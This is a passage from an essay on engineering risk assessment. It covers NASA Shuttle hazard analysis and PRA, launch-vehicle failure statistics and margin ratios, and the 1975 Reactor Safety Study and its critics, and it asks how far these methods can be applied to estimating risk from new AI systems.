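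The Rogers Commission, which investigated the Challenger accident, traced how NASA had classified the booster joint. In 1980 NASA listed the joint as redundant because the second O-ring was supposed to hold if the first one leaked. Tests then showed that pressure inside the booster could bend the joint enough to stop the second ring from sealing. In December 1982 NASA reclassified the joint as a single point of failure that could kill the crew. The following March, managers waived the rule that required a backup, and flights continued.

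Engineers had used FMEA to identify which part would fail, how it would fail and what the consequences would be, three years in advance and without a failure rate. But the analysis did not show how likely the failure was, and the joint was one of many critical items.

Flight experience could have provided that indication. Johnson's (2012) *JSC Safety and Mission Assurance Space Shuttle Program Legacy Report* lists problems with the boosters' gas seals on 14 of the 24 flights before Challenger, including every one of the last ten. Jones describes the sociologist Diane Vaughan's interpretation of this record, in which managers followed the rules and repeatedly reviewed the damage through the normal procedure, but each safe return made the damage look more acceptable. Vaughan called this process the "normalization of deviance".

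The statistics did not support that confidence. By the rule of three, 24 flights without a loss are compatible with a risk of up to about 12% per flight, slightly more than the 1 in 10 that NASA later reconstructed. Managers also had reason to expect a higher risk than usual on the day of the accident, because engineers had warned that it was much colder than at any previous launch. But the engineers could not prove the launch was unsafe, and the formal procedure required quantitative data to stop it.

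Columbia's accident followed a similar pattern. NASA knew that foam came off the tank and could damage the orbiter. Johnson lists at least nine earlier flights with notable damage to the heat shield, the worst in 1988, though foam may not have caused all of it. But the models engineers used to predict the damage were poorly validated for impacts on the front edge of the wing. According to the accident board's findings, published by Spaceflight Now, the foam hit Columbia there at about 775 feet per second (850 km/h).

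### The audit of 1988

After the Challenger accident, the Rogers Commission asked for an outside audit of NASA's hazard analysis. The National Research Council published the audit in 1988 as *Post-Challenger Evaluation of Space Shuttle Risk Assessment and Management*. Alton Slay, a retired Air Force general, chaired the committee. John Garrick, co-author of the 1981 definition of risk, was a member for its first five months.

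The committee was "favorably impressed" by the effort that NASA and its contractors had made, but wanted changes in how they used the results. It examined the waivers that allowed critical items to fly, and called for independent review of the arguments for keeping those items. It also wanted NASA to set priorities among them and develop quantitative measures of relative risk. A ranking based on flight damage could have moved the O-ring joint towards the top.

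The auditors also asked for engineering analysis of the Shuttle as an integrated whole, and for new flight data to reach the risk analysts promptly. Integrated analysis matters for hazards such as foam, which can damage the orbiter without endangering the tank it comes from. The committee criticised an apparent reliance on boards and panels to make decisions, and differences in procedure between NASA's centres.

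Hamlin and colleagues later gave much the same explanation for NASA's turn to PRA. FMEA and hazard analysis had been useful for finding risks, but their qualitative results made it difficult to rank the risks and impossible to add them up. The full PRAs made both possible. In 2006, launch debris ranked first, with a 1 in 250 chance of destroying the Shuttle. By 2009, after NASA had reduced foam loss and added inspection, repair and rescue in orbit, launch debris ranked third, at 1 in 840. Strikes by micrometeoroids and orbital debris now ranked first, at 1 in 277.

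### Hazards that nobody had listed

NASA had listed the O-rings and the foam as hazards but underrated them. Orr, who worked on the Shuttle's flight software, documents several other hazards that the Shuttle flew with before anyone had listed them.

In September 1981 a Shuttle crew was simulating an emergency landing in Spain when all four primary computers in the simulator froze. If a third engine failed at a particular moment after the second, an interrupted program restarted with an invalid value and sent the computers into an endless loop. The software on the first flight, five months earlier, had contained the same error, though the backup computer could have taken over.

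By August 1984, accumulated software changes had introduced another error, in which two routines could run in the same cycle and delay the commands for separating the boosters. Engineers believed the hardware would tolerate the delay but requested a test, which showed that it did not. Orr puts the chance of the bad timing at 1 in 6. NASA discovered the problem within hours of a planned launch and postponed the launch to install a patch. An FMEA of the hardware had no broken part to find, because the danger came from a mismatch between the software's timing and what the hardware would accept.

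A third error was in the software on 24 missions before a tester discovered it, six weeks after the Challenger accident. In a rare emergency, it would have cut off fuel to the jets that steered the orbiter, and the backup computer could not have restored the flow. Orr counts more than 300 software errors still undiscovered at the time of the accident, although after flights resumed in 1988, testers found no more life-threatening errors in software that had flown.

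The table separates the two kinds of missed hazard.

| Hazard | Status before discovery or accident | What was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Leak through a booster joint | On the critical items list from 1980 | A realistic likelihood, especially in the cold |
| Foam striking the wing | Known from earlier flights | A valid model of the damage |
| Delayed command to separate the boosters | Unlisted | Knowledge of how software and hardware interacted |
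| Loss of fuel to the steering jets | Unlisted on 24 flights | A test of a rare sequence of events |

Benjamin and colleagues seem to be right that underappreciated risks mattered more than unknown ones on the Shuttle's first flight. Their claim that testing had largely removed the unknown risks by then is too generous about software, which NASA added to the Shuttle PRA only after Orr's analysis and which does not appear among the ten leading scenarios of 2009. But the reconstruction puts the software risk on the first flight at only 1 in 600, about 2% of the total.

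The comparison has a built-in bias because the reconstruction can include only hazards that people discovered before the Shuttle retired.

### Separating known risk from the rest

Benjamin and colleagues tried to measure how much a careful analysis would have missed. They call a risk unknown if the analysts left it out and underappreciated if they included it but gave it too little weight. They then compare the total risk with the known part:

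K = total risk ÷ known risk.

For the Shuttle, they took the total risk from Hamlin's reconstruction. They estimated the known part as what the same PRA would have shown if neither accident had happened. To do this, they replaced the early risks of booster failure and debris strikes with modern values, about 1 in 1,500 and 1 in 940, and recalculated the total. Just before the 25th flight, Challenger's last, the total risk was about 1 in 10, or about five times the known risk, so a detailed PRA would have predicted about 1 in 50. By the 87th flight, when NASA understood the booster joint but still underestimated the risk from foam, the ratio K had fallen to about 3.

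The weak point in this calculation is its use of modern values for what an analyst in 1985 would have calculated about the old hardware. Those values describe boosters and tanks that NASA had improved because of the accidents. An analyst in 1985 might have estimated a much higher risk after taking the 14 flights with seal problems seriously, or a lower risk if they shared the managers' confidence. Nobody carried out that PRA, so the factor of five is the error of a hypothetical study.

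Other rockets provide evidence from actual failures. Benjamin and colleagues studied 19 launch systems that entered service between 1957 and 1998. Among systems with at least five launches, 28% of the first five launches failed, compared with about 7% of all launches in the sample. For three systems with long records, they estimated the early failure rate from the launches up to the tenth failure. Atlas, an American rocket, had ten failures in its first 19 launches, a rate of 53%. In effect, they attributed the steep early improvement to removing unknown and underappreciated risks, and the slow later improvement to reducing known ones.

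| Vehicle | K at the start | Known risk at the start ÷ risk when mature | Circumstances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soyuz and Molniya | About 10 | 2.0 | Soviet programme under extreme time pressure |
| Space Shuttle | About 5, before flight 25 | About 2 | Significant time pressure, new design |
| Atlas | About 3 | 1.6 | American programme under moderately strong time pressure |
| Delta | About 1 | 1.7 | Improved version of the earlier Thor rocket |

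The pattern makes sense. Thor had failed in five of its ten launches in its first year, and Delta's designers replaced the parts that had proved unreliable, so many problems had already been found before Delta first flew. But Benjamin and colleagues chose their explanations after seeing the results, and four vehicles are too few to separate the effects of time pressure from those of new technology or management style. The split between known and unknown risk is also uncertain for rockets that never had a PRA. Benjamin and colleagues acknowledge that other methods applied to the same data have given quite different initial failure rates.

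### How risk falls with flights

When the authors fitted curves to the early part of each record, total risk declined at about the same rate for all four vehicles:

P(n) = P(0) × e^(−0.018n),

where n is the number of flights. Risk halves when 0.018n equals ln 2, or about 0.69, which takes 38 or 39 flights. The authors round this to 40.

They attribute the common rate to engineers in every programme trying to eliminate the cause of each failure as soon as it appeared. If that is right, flying alone does not reduce risk. A failure has to occur, and somebody has to find the cause and fix it.

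The curve fits the Shuttle poorly. If risk halved every 40 flights, it would fall by about a third over the first 25, but Hamlin found no appreciable improvement in that period. Signs of trouble appeared on most flights, and NASA did not act on them. The smooth curve averages long stretches of little progress with sudden drops in risk after disasters.

In *Synthesizing a New Launch Vehicle Failure Probability Based on Historical Flight Data*, Cross and Vesely (2018) counted failures in the first two flights of new rockets since 1980, by developers that already had at least five successful launches. Fifteen of the 151 flights failed, or about 1 in 10. Predicted risk is lower, they say, because a PRA usually describes a mature vehicle, after engineers have removed the errors in design, installation and quality control that cause early failures.

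For a hypothetical new rocket, Cross and Vesely estimated a failure probability of about 1 in 7 before its first flight and 1 in 75 after ten flights without a failure. This is a much faster decline than a halving every 40 flights. Cross and Vesely assumed that all ten flights would succeed and used data from experienced developers, whereas Benjamin and colleagues included the early Soviet and American programmes. Since the two rates differ so much even for rockets, a developer should hesitate to apply either to another kind of system.

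### A margin for what the analysis leaves out

Benjamin and colleagues turned their ratios into a rule for new systems. The margin ratio M is the extra risk to allow for, as a multiple of the known risk, so M = K − 1 and

total risk = known risk × (1 + M).

Their guidelines, somewhat simplified, are as follows.

| Margin ratio | Kind of system | Based on |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | At least 125 flights of the same or an equivalent system, with risk that has levelled off | All four vehicles after 125 flights |
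| About 1 | Mild time pressure, safety ahead of cost and schedule, familiar technology | Delta |
| About 2 | New technology, with either moderate time pressure and safety no higher a priority than cost, or strong pressure and safety first | Atlas; the Shuttle if its later improvements had been in place |
| About 4 | New technology, strong time pressure, and cost or schedule at least as important as safety | The Shuttle's first 75 flights |
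| Up to 9 | Extreme time pressure, safety well behind cost or schedule, technology well beyond past experience | Soyuz and Molniya |

Suppose a PRA gives a new vehicle a 1 in 1,000 chance of loss per flight, and its programme resembles the early Shuttle's. With M = 4, the total risk is 0.001 × 5 = 0.005, or 1 in 200. If officials will accept at most a 1 in 1,000 risk from all causes on the first flight, the PRA estimate must be 1 in 5,000 or lower.

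The table gives Delta a margin ratio of about 1, but the ratio should be 0 by the paper's own finding that Delta's total risk at the start was about equal to its known risk. The extra allowance may be sensible caution, but the paper does not explain it.

The rule also cannot make up for a poor estimate. Applying the margin to the highest figure in the Wiggins study, 1 in 1,000, gives 1 in 200, which is still about 17 times lower than the reconstructed risk on the first flight. The managers' 1 in 100,000 becomes 1 in 20,000. Benjamin and colleagues therefore restrict the rule to known risks that agree with results from similar systems with substantial operating experience and that come from a full PRA rather than a partial one, however careful.

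The choice between rows depends largely on human factors. *A Prognostic Launch Vehicle Probability of Failure Assessment Methodology for Conceptual Systems* (Williams, Ross and Nieberding) reviewed more than 50 failures and other serious incidents, mostly in spaceflight, and found that human error was the dominant root cause. For example, a Titan rocket tumbled in 1999 because someone had entered a wrong value in the flight software. The checkers did not understand the value well enough to notice, the testers used default values instead of the real ones, and launch staff saw something odd but did not follow it up. A calculation built from component failure rates would not have accounted for any of these errors.

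### Whether the margin can transfer to AI

Many AI projects combine new technology with strong time pressure, which would put them in the lower half of the table. But the developer of a new AI agent can't rely on this rule to cover whatever the analysis has left out, because it needs a sound figure to multiply by five. Benjamin and colleagues require similar systems with long records, and a new kind of AI system has none, so the result would still be a guess.

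It is also unclear what would count as a flight for an AI model. A launch uses the whole vehicle, and everybody can see whether it reaches orbit. If one session with a model counted as a flight, a popular model would pass 125 flights within minutes of its release, and its margin in the table would fall to zero before anyone had looked at the results. Li, Hays and colleagues needed thousands of coding sessions to certify even a modest bound on new kinds of failure, which suggests that engineers learn far less from a session than from a launch. A better unit would be a failure that engineers have detected, explained and repaired, and by that count a model with a million users could still be at an early stage.

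Cross and Vesely count a rocket as new if it has a new engine or a different upper stage. By the same standard, a retrained model would also be new. But Cross and Vesely allow credit for parts that have flown before. In their example, familiar booster motors and upper-stage engines lower the estimated risk on the first flight from about 1 in 7 to 1 in 11. An AI developer could similarly claim credit for an unchanged permission system or monitor. Credit for parts of the model itself is harder to justify, because the effects of retraining are not confined to one part. Even small changes can add substantial risk, as when replacing the gas used to apply the Shuttle's foam nearly doubled the total risk.

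The decline in risk also depended on people noticing failures and fixing their causes. When a rocket explodes, engineers investigate, and the fleet usually stays on the ground until they have found the cause. An AI agent might introduce a security flaw that nobody notices for months, while thousands of copies of the same model make the same mistake elsewhere. Once someone notices, the developer may be able to train the behaviour away without learning what caused it, but then cannot be sure it is gone in situations the tests did not cover.

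Even NASA, which could take its hardware apart after every flight, left the booster joint unrepaired through 14 flights with seal problems. An AI developer who wants to claim that risk is falling would need records of how many failures were found, explained and permanently fixed. Without those records, the developer has no grounds for reducing the margin, however many sessions the system has run. A margin ratio of 4 is better treated as a reminder that the calculated figure is probably too low than as an estimate of the size of the error.

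## Nuclear reactors: from worst credible accidents to the 1975 Reactor Safety Study

The first people to regulate nuclear reactors had no accident statistics, because hardly any reactors had run. In the United States the job fell to the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which also promoted nuclear power. In 1947 it set up a Reactor Safeguards Committee, which the physicist Edward Teller led in its early years. According to Bartel (2016), in *WASH-1400 The Reactor Safety Study*, the committee proposed a zone around each reactor where nobody should live:

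radius in miles = 0.01 × √(power in kilowatts).

The formula gave a 250-megawatt reactor at Hanford, the Washington State site that made plutonium for weapons, an exclusion radius of five miles. Using it required setting aside land, but not listing possible accidents or estimating their probabilities. For Hanford's larger reactors, the circles soon extended beyond the site.

Regulators kept the idea that distance can make up for inexperience. Early siting guidance, now in the files of the AEC's successor, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), placed novel and unproven reactors at isolated sites and based the degree of isolation on how much experience existed. The developer of a new AI agent can similarly limit which real systems it can reach until people have watched it work.

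### Designing for the worst credible accident

Isolation suited weapons reactors better than power stations, which had to be near their customers. For power stations, regulators relied on the maximum credible accident. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission defines the term as the accident that would expose the surrounding public to at least as much radiation as any other that seems credible during the plant's lifetime.

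Designers first listed the events they considered credible, such as a ruptured coolant pipe, an ejected control rod or a stopped main pump. They then worked out how much radiation the worst one would release. Usually they assumed that much of the reactor's core melted and released radioactive material into the containment, the nearly leaktight building around the reactor. They also assumed that the containment stayed intact and leaked only at its design rate. If people outside would receive less than the permitted dose, the design and the site were acceptable.

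Regulators also wanted defence in depth, meaning several independent layers of protection, so that no single failure would expose the public. For instance, an emergency cooling system was meant to keep the core from melting, and the containment to hold in radioactive material if it melted anyway.

None of this required estimating probabilities. The plant had to survive a loss of grid power because that was considered credible, but it did not have to survive a meteor strike. An engineer could calculate how strong a wall had to be from the pressure it had to resist, without asking how often that pressure would occur. This was a great advantage for a machine with no history. But the method assumed that a plant designed for the worst credible accident would also withstand all the lesser ones, and it relied on people agreeing about which accidents were credible.

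The accident that received the most attention was a complete break of a large coolant pipe. Regulators assumed that safety systems able to cope with it could also cope with a small leak. Bartel explains that a large break empties the reactor quickly and the pressure falls, so high-volume, low-pressure pumps can refill it. But a small leak drains the reactor slowly while the pressure stays high, and those pumps cannot force water in. The plant then needs high-pressure pumps and operators who understand what is happening.

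The assumption about containment also proved wrong. *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* (Wellock, 2021) describes how experts reviewing two large new reactors in 1966 realised that a molten core might melt through the reactor vessel and breach the containment, a problem that became known as the China syndrome. A cooling failure could therefore cause the containment to fail, although designers had treated the two as independent layers of protection. General Electric, which built one of the reactors, proposed making the emergency cooling so reliable that a meltdown would not be credible. The AEC kept its containment requirements but largely accepted the argument about cooling, and moved research money from molten cores to tests of the cooling systems.

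A 1969 dispute over emergency shutdown showed how loosely the word "credible" was defined. E. P. Epler, a consultant to the AEC's safety advisers, pointed out that every plant had a disturbance requiring shutdown about once a year. He estimated that the shutdown system would fail about once in 1,000 demands, so a country with 1,000 reactors could expect one such failure a year. General Electric put the chance at less than one in 400 trillion. Stephen Hanauer, an AEC adviser, called that figure "nonsense", and other experts' estimates ranged from one in 100 to one in 10,000. All four American reactor manufacturers nevertheless argued that the accident was not credible.

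Calling an accident incredible is a claim about its probability, even without a number. During this dispute the AEC's staff finally gave numbers, an informal target of one in a million for a major accident and one in 10 million for any one scenario. Wellock notes that nobody could verify such targets. If the targets are annual, the rule of three implies that supporting the one-in-10-million figure would take 30 million reactor-years without the accident, or 1,000 reactors running for 30,000 years.

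### Early attempts to calculate the odds

Engineers had been trying to estimate accident probabilities since the early 1950s. In 1953 the head of statistics at General Electric's Hanford operation proposed treating a disaster as a chain of small malfunctions and mistakes, estimating the probability of each link, and combining the estimates. Eight months later the company concluded that it couldn't get a realistic answer. Its staff had trouble imagining all the paths to failure, and the failure records weren't in a form the calculation could use. Neither the statisticians nor the engineers knew both reactors and statistics.

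In 1957 Brookhaven National Laboratory published WASH-740, a study of the worst that could happen at a large power reactor. If the coolant escaped and both the emergency cooling and the containment failed, the accident could kill 3,400 people and cause $7 billion of damage. The Atomic Energy Commission polled experts on the likelihood and arrived at about one in a million per reactor-year. Some experts refused to give a number because that would suggest the likelihood could be known.

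Congress asked for an update in 1964. Reactors had grown, which raised the estimated worst case to perhaps 45,000 deaths. The AEC hoped that a low probability would put this in perspective and hired a contractor, Planning Research Corporation, which produced two estimates. The first, based on the short operating record, put the chance of a major accident at no more than one in 500 per year of reactor operation. This was only an upper limit, but with 1,000 reactors it would allow two accidents a year. The second, based on judgement, failure data and diagrams of the plant's systems, put the chance between one in 100 million and one in 10 quadrillion per year. The two results differed by a factor of at least 200,000, and the AEC did not publish the update.

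Apollo's best-known estimate had proved far too pessimistic, but the contractor's second estimate was too optimistic. Bartel reports that the AEC traced much of the error to uncertainty about common-cause failures. An analyst who ignores these can make an accident look arbitrarily unlikely by adding backups and multiplying their failure probabilities.

### Combining event trees and fault trees

Bell Laboratories developed fault trees for American missiles in 1962, and reactor engineers soon adopted them. In Britain, F. R. Farmer was dissatisfied with the arbitrary choice of design accidents and proposed in 1967 that regulators consider a whole range of accidents, each with a probability and a consequence, and tolerate large releases of radioactivity only if they were very rare.

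The AEC also had political reasons to try again. Senator Mike Gravel, a critic of nuclear power, had asked to see the unpublished update. The AEC refused but promised a new study. Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, directed it, and Saul Levine of the AEC ran it day to day. The resulting *Reactor Safety Study* (Nuclear Regulatory Commission, 1975), often called WASH-1400, took 60 people three years and cost about $4 million. Rasmussen's team worked independently of the AEC's regulators, but the AEC's leaders wanted the study to reassure the public. One commissioner had a section added comparing nuclear accidents with everyday risks.

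The team examined two plants, Surry in Virginia and Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania, which represented the two main types of American reactor. It had planned to rely on fault trees but found them poorly suited to describing how safety systems affect one another during an accident. It therefore used event trees to lay out the possible accident sequences, and fault trees to calculate the probability that each system in a sequence would fail.

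The study illustrates this with a large pipe break. The outcome then depends on whether there is electric power, whether the emergency cooling works, whether sprays and filters remove radioactive material from the air inside the containment, and whether the containment holds. Each of the four can succeed or fail, which gives 2⁴ = 16 sequences. But without power the other systems cannot operate, and a molten core will eventually breach the containment anyway. Removing the impossible or redundant branches leaves seven sequences. Each removed branch reflects a dependence between safeguards that an analyst would have missed by multiplying four separate probabilities.

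### A worked example

A simplified plant with invented numbers shows how the two kinds of tree fit together. Suppose a small leak occurs once in 100 reactor-years. Either of two emergency pumps can replace the lost water. Both need electric power, which requires a control battery and current from either the grid or a diesel generator.

| Basic event | Symbol | Chance of failure when needed |
|---|---|---|
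| Pump 1 fails | A | 1 in 1,000 |
| Pump 2 fails | B | 1 in 1,000 |
| Control battery fails | C | 1 in 100,000 |
| Grid supply fails | G | 1 in 1,000 |
| Diesel generator fails | D | 1 in 100 |

The top event of the fault tree, T, is "no emergency water reaches the core". Below it, a plus sign means "or", and writing two symbols side by side means "and". Power is lost, W, if the battery fails or if both supplies fail:

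W = C + GD.

Pump 1 delivers nothing if it fails or has no power, and the same goes for pump 2. Both must deliver nothing for the top event to occur:

T = (A + W)(B + W) = AB + AW + BW + W.

If power is lost, the top event occurs whatever the pumps do, so AW and BW add nothing to W and can be removed:

T = AB + W = AB + C + GD.

The plant therefore has three minimal cut sets: both pumps, the battery alone, and the grid with the diesel generator. If the basic events are independent, the cut sets have probabilities of 1, 10 and 10 in a million, respectively. Because these probabilities are small, the analyst can add them to get about 21 failures per million demands.

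Calculating each pump's failure probability with its power supply included, and then multiplying the two results, gives about 1 in a million. That is 20 times too low because it treats the shared power supply as two separate ones.

One cut set contains a single event, the battery, so this plant would break Apollo's rule against fatal single failures, however rarely batteries fail.

The result now goes into the event tree. A million reactor-years would bring 10,000 leaks. Suppose the containment fails in one meltdown out of ten.

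| Emergency cooling | Containment | Outcome | Times per million reactor-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works | Not needed | Core stays intact | Almost 10,000 |
| Fails | Holds | Core melts, small release | 0.19 |
| Fails | Fails | Core melts, large release | 0.02 |

The last two rows are correct only if the containment is equally likely to fail whatever stopped the cooling. If it instead depended on the same electricity as the cooling and always failed without it, large releases would occur about 0.2 times per million reactor-years, ten times as often as in the table, because loss of power accounts for 20 of the 21 cooling failures. Rasmussen's team therefore gave the same system different failure probabilities in different accident sequences.

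### When safeguards fail together

The example still treats the two pumps as independent. If each fails once in 1,000 demands, both fail together once in a million. But one mechanic may have serviced both incorrectly, or both may contain a part from the same faulty batch. Suppose that 5% of each pump's failures come from causes that disable both. The chance of losing both is then

0.05 × 0.001 + (0.95 × 0.001)² ≈ 0.000051,

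or 51 in a million, about fifty times the independent figure. In the worked example, this raises the chance of losing emergency cooling from 21 in a million to 71, and the pumps become the plant's main weakness.

A third identical pump would barely help if it could fail from the same causes as the other two, lowering the chance of losing all the pumps from 51 in a million to 50. A pump of a different design, in a different room and serviced by different people, could help much more. The same reasoning applies to digital reactor controls that run identical software in every backup channel.

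The 5% is hard to estimate because records of single pump failures do not reveal it and double failures are too rare to measure well. Rasmussen's team called common-cause failure, which it termed "common mode" failure, the most uncertain area of the study. The team looked for shared causes while drawing the event trees and fault trees, and again when putting in the numbers. It also calculated the most harm an overlooked common cause could do, and re-examined the systems where that harm was large. An analyst can use this last step to decide where to look even if the true fraction is unknown.

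On 22 March 1975, while the team was finishing its work, a fire at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama burned for seven hours and affected more than 1,600 electrical cables, 628 of them important to safety. The cables served the power, controls and instruments of systems that were supposed to back one another up. The operators could not monitor the plant normally and had to make emergency repairs to shut the reactor down safely.

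A fault tree drawn from circuit diagrams shows what each cable does but not which cables run side by side. To find this hazard, an analyst has to take a plan of the building and ask what a fire in each place would destroy. How often fires start matters only for deciding how much to spend on dealing with the hazard. The final version of the study, published seven months later, included an estimate of the chance that a similar fire would damage a core.

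### One core melt in 20,000 reactor-years

Rasmussen's team estimated that a reactor core would melt about once in 20,000 reactor-years, or a 1 in 200 chance each year of a meltdown among the 100 reactors then expected in the United States. The team expected most meltdowns to kill nobody outside the plant. It put the chance of an accident killing 1,000 or more people soon afterwards at one in a million per year for all 100 reactors, about the same as for a meteor striking a populated area.

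American commercial reactors of these types had by then run for about 200 reactor-years without a meltdown. By the rule of three, that record alone could rule out only meltdown rates above 1 in 67 per reactor-year. The study's estimate was 300 times lower than that limit, and the difference came from its event trees, fault trees and component data.

The team took most of those data from coal and oil power stations, chemical plants and other industries, because a few hundred reactor-years were too few to measure how often most parts failed. It then adjusted the records for radiation and hot steam. The ranges of uncertainty usually spanned a factor of 10 or 100, and sometimes 1,000. The team argued that a risk estimate can tolerate errors that would spoil a comparison between two designs. It also reported that its predictions for whole systems agreed closely with experience wherever measurements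 existed. The study managed without accident data because it had failure data for familiar parts, and anyone adapting PRA to an AI model has no comparable stock of parts to take such data from.

Reactor experts had long said that a meltdown was a one-in-a-million event, and in May 1973 Rasmussen gave the AEC a similar figure, based mainly on judgement. The 1974 draft used the completed trees to calculate a figure of one in 17,000, almost 60 times higher, which surprised even the study team. Small leaks, human errors and common-cause failures contributed far more to the risk than the large pipe break that had dominated safety work.

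The trees also showed a weak point at Surry. The operators changed their inspection procedure, which cut the probability of one major accident sequence by a factor of 20, according to the *TMI-2 Reports Summary* (1979) from the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island.

The team left some hazards out of the total. It did not fully cover sabotage because it could find no convincing way to estimate the probability. It also admitted that nobody could prove the list of accident sequences was complete, though it thought a serious omission was unlikely.

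### The Lewis review

Critics attacked the study as soon as it appeared, and in 1977 the NRC appointed seven experts under the physicist Harold Lewis to review it. *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues, 1978) was more favourable to the study than critics had hoped and more damaging than supporters had hoped.

The reviewers judged the combination of fault trees and event trees sound and recommended that the NRC use it more widely. They credited the study with making reactor safety more rational and with mapping the course of many possible accidents. They could not tell whether its probabilities were too high or too low, but they were certain that its margins of error were "greatly understated". They blamed inadequate data, poor treatment of common-cause failures and some incorrect statistical methods. They were also not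 convinced that fires, earthquakes and accidents started by people added as little to the risk as the study claimed.

Some of the study's errors overstated the risk. For example, it gave operators little credit for improvising, as they had at Browns Ferry. Since nobody could weigh the pessimistic assumptions against the optimistic ones, the reviewers did not offer a corrected figure. One of them, Frank von Hippel, doubted that the method could ever show with high confidence that meltdowns were much rarer than the operating record alone could establish.

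The reviewers criticized the executive summary most harshly, and it was the part most readers relied on. It compared uncertain calculations of reactor risk with well-measured risks such as plane crashes, without adequately explaining how much less certain the calculations were.

They also advised that when a system lacks data, analysts can still use the trees to discover how accidents might unfold, as long as they state the limits of their knowledge and are not pressured to quantify what cannot be quantified. This is good advice, because people usually judge the technique by the number it produces. But it assumes that analysts know enough about the system to draw the trees. Rasmussen's team did, because although reactors were new, pumps, pipes and the physics of melting fuel were already familiar.

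In January 1979 the NRC accepted the review. It withdrew its endorsement of the executive summary and said it did not regard the study's estimate of overall risk as reliable. It also told its staff to keep using the parts of the study where the data were adequate, and it supported wider use of PRA. Newspapers reported only the rejection, and many of the staff in effect took the decision the same way. *The Reactor Safety Study*, a short NRC history, quotes a later head of reactor regulation who recalled a "chilling effect".

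### Did the study foresee Three Mile Island?

Two months later, on 28 March 1979, a pump failed at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. The backup pumps delivered no water because of a maintenance error. Pressure in the reactor rose and a relief valve opened as designed, but it stuck open and let coolant escape. The control panel indicated that the valve had closed. The operators, misled by their instruments, turned off the emergency cooling, and part of the core melted. The containment held, and people outside received no significant dose of radiation.

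Staff of the commission that President Carter appointed to investigate the Three Mile Island accident argued that the Reactor Safety Study had given fair warning. The study discussed a relief valve failing to close and based the likelihood on experience with real valves. It noted that such a leak could lead to a meltdown if the core was not cooled, and that operators would have to act to prevent one. It also ranked small leaks and plant disturbances above large pipe breaks as sources of risk. The staff complained that the NRC and the industry had still focused on large breaks.

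Others think this gives the study too much credit. Bartel points out that it did not contain the sequence in which operators misread an instrument and so turned off pumps they needed. Its analysts had examined a Westinghouse reactor at Surry, whereas the one at Three Mile Island was a different design, by Babcock & Wilcox. Benjamin and colleagues go further, arguing that the core melted mainly because the control room's instruments were inadequate, and that the study left this out of its estimate of the chance of losing emergency cooling.

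Readers also risk picking out successful predictions afterwards, because in a report of many volumes they can find a passage to match almost any accident. Jonah's forum post *The WASH-1400 Reactor Safety Study* makes this objection to the study's passage on tidal waves, which looked prophetic after the Fukushima accident.

The objection about hindsight does not apply to small leaks. In September 1978, six months before the accident, Lewis and colleagues identified small leaks, plant disturbances and human error as major findings of the study, and criticised the NRC for not giving them enough priority.

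The two sides are arguing about different kinds of prediction. The study correctly identified the class of accident that deserved attention, and it needed rough failure rates to do so because large and small leaks were both already known hazards. It did not identify the misleading panel, and failure rates for valves would not have helped with that or with the indicator light on Thomas's pressurised tank. An analyst would have had to sit in the control room and ask, for each instrument, what the operators would do if they misunderstood it.

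### Three accidents in 15,000 reactor-years

Benjamin and colleagues compare the study's estimate with experience up to 2014, by which time the world's commercial reactors had run for about 15,000 reactor-years. Cores had melted at Three Mile Island, at Chernobyl in the Soviet Union in 1986 and at Fukushima in Japan in 2011. That is one accident per 5,000 reactor-years, four times the predicted rate.

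If the true rate had been 1 in 20,000, the expected number of accidents would have been 15,000 ÷ 20,000 = 0.75. For rare, independent accidents, the Poisson formula gives the chance of three or more:

1 − e^(−0.75) × (1 + 0.75 + 0.75²/2) ≈ 0.04.

If the estimate were right, a record this bad or worse would have had about a 4% chance. That counts against the estimate but does not refute it. With only three accidents, the 95% confidence interval for the rate runs from about 1 in 24,000 to 1 in 1,700, which just includes the estimate of 1 in 20,000.

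Benjamin and colleagues also calculate the rate for the early years alone. Two of the accidents happened within the first 4,000 reactor-years, or one per 2,000 reactor-years, which is ten times the predicted rate. They conclude that the total risk when the study appeared was 4 to 10 times what it predicted, similar to the gap they found for early rockets. The higher figure is less convincing, because ending the period soon after an accident makes the rate look high.

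It is also debatable whether Chernobyl belongs in the test. Rasmussen's team examined two American plants and applied the results to 100 American reactors. Chernobyl had a very different reactor with no Western-style containment building, and its operators were running an experiment at the time. Without Chernobyl, and with the same number of reactor-years, the chance of two or more accidents is about 17%, which is unremarkable.

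Counting each melted core at Fukushima separately pushes the result the other way. After an earthquake, the plant's emergency power started as planned, but a tsunami then disabled it and three cores melted. The study gave its estimate per reactor, so one can argue that there have been five core melts rather than three. The formula would give five or more a chance of only 0.1%, but it assumes that accidents are independent, and one tsunami caused three of these. A common cause can disable separate reactors as easily as separate pumps, and an estimate for a single reactor doesn't measure how often several on the same site will melt together.

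The study's summary allowed for its accident probabilities to be wrong by a factor of 5 either way. If that applied to core melts, the rate could have been as high as 1 in 4,000 per reactor-year, and three or more accidents would have had about a 72% chance. The record is therefore evidence only against the central figure. The staff of the President's Commission had used the wide range in a similar way. They calculated a 13% chance of an accident by the time of Three Mile Island from the study's best estimates, and 80% from its upper limits, and concluded that the accident was consistent with the study. A range that includes both 13% and 80% is very hard to contradict. The staff were apparently counting less severe accidents as well, because a rate of 1 in 20,000 gives only a 2% chance over about 400 reactor-years.

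Benjamin and colleagues defend the study's estimate for accidents from known risks. They attribute Three Mile Island and Chernobyl to unknown or underappreciated risks, because the analysis left out the instruments and the operators' errors, and Fukushima to a known risk. That leaves one accident from known risks in 15,000 reactor-years, close to the predicted 1 in 20,000. But the agreement rests on a single accident, and they acknowledge that some people would call Fukushima's risk underappreciated. The study supports that view, since it mentioned tidal waves but expected them to add little to the risk. If Fukushima is reclassified, no accident from known risks remains, and by the rule of three we can conclude only that such accidents are rarer than about one in 5,000 reactor-years.

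## Digital control systems: comparing techniques on the same designs

Rasmussen's team could take failure rates for pumps and valves from coal and oil power stations, but a new control program has no such record. As nuclear plants replaced analogue controls with digital ones, engineers wanted to know which hazard analysis techniques would still work. Several groups have since applied two or more techniques to the same design and compared the results.

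### When software works as intended

A program does not wear out as a pump does. Leveson (2026) writes in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* that most software-related losses come from errors in the requirements. In these cases, the program does what its developers intended, but they misunderstood the machine it controls or overlooked a possible situation.

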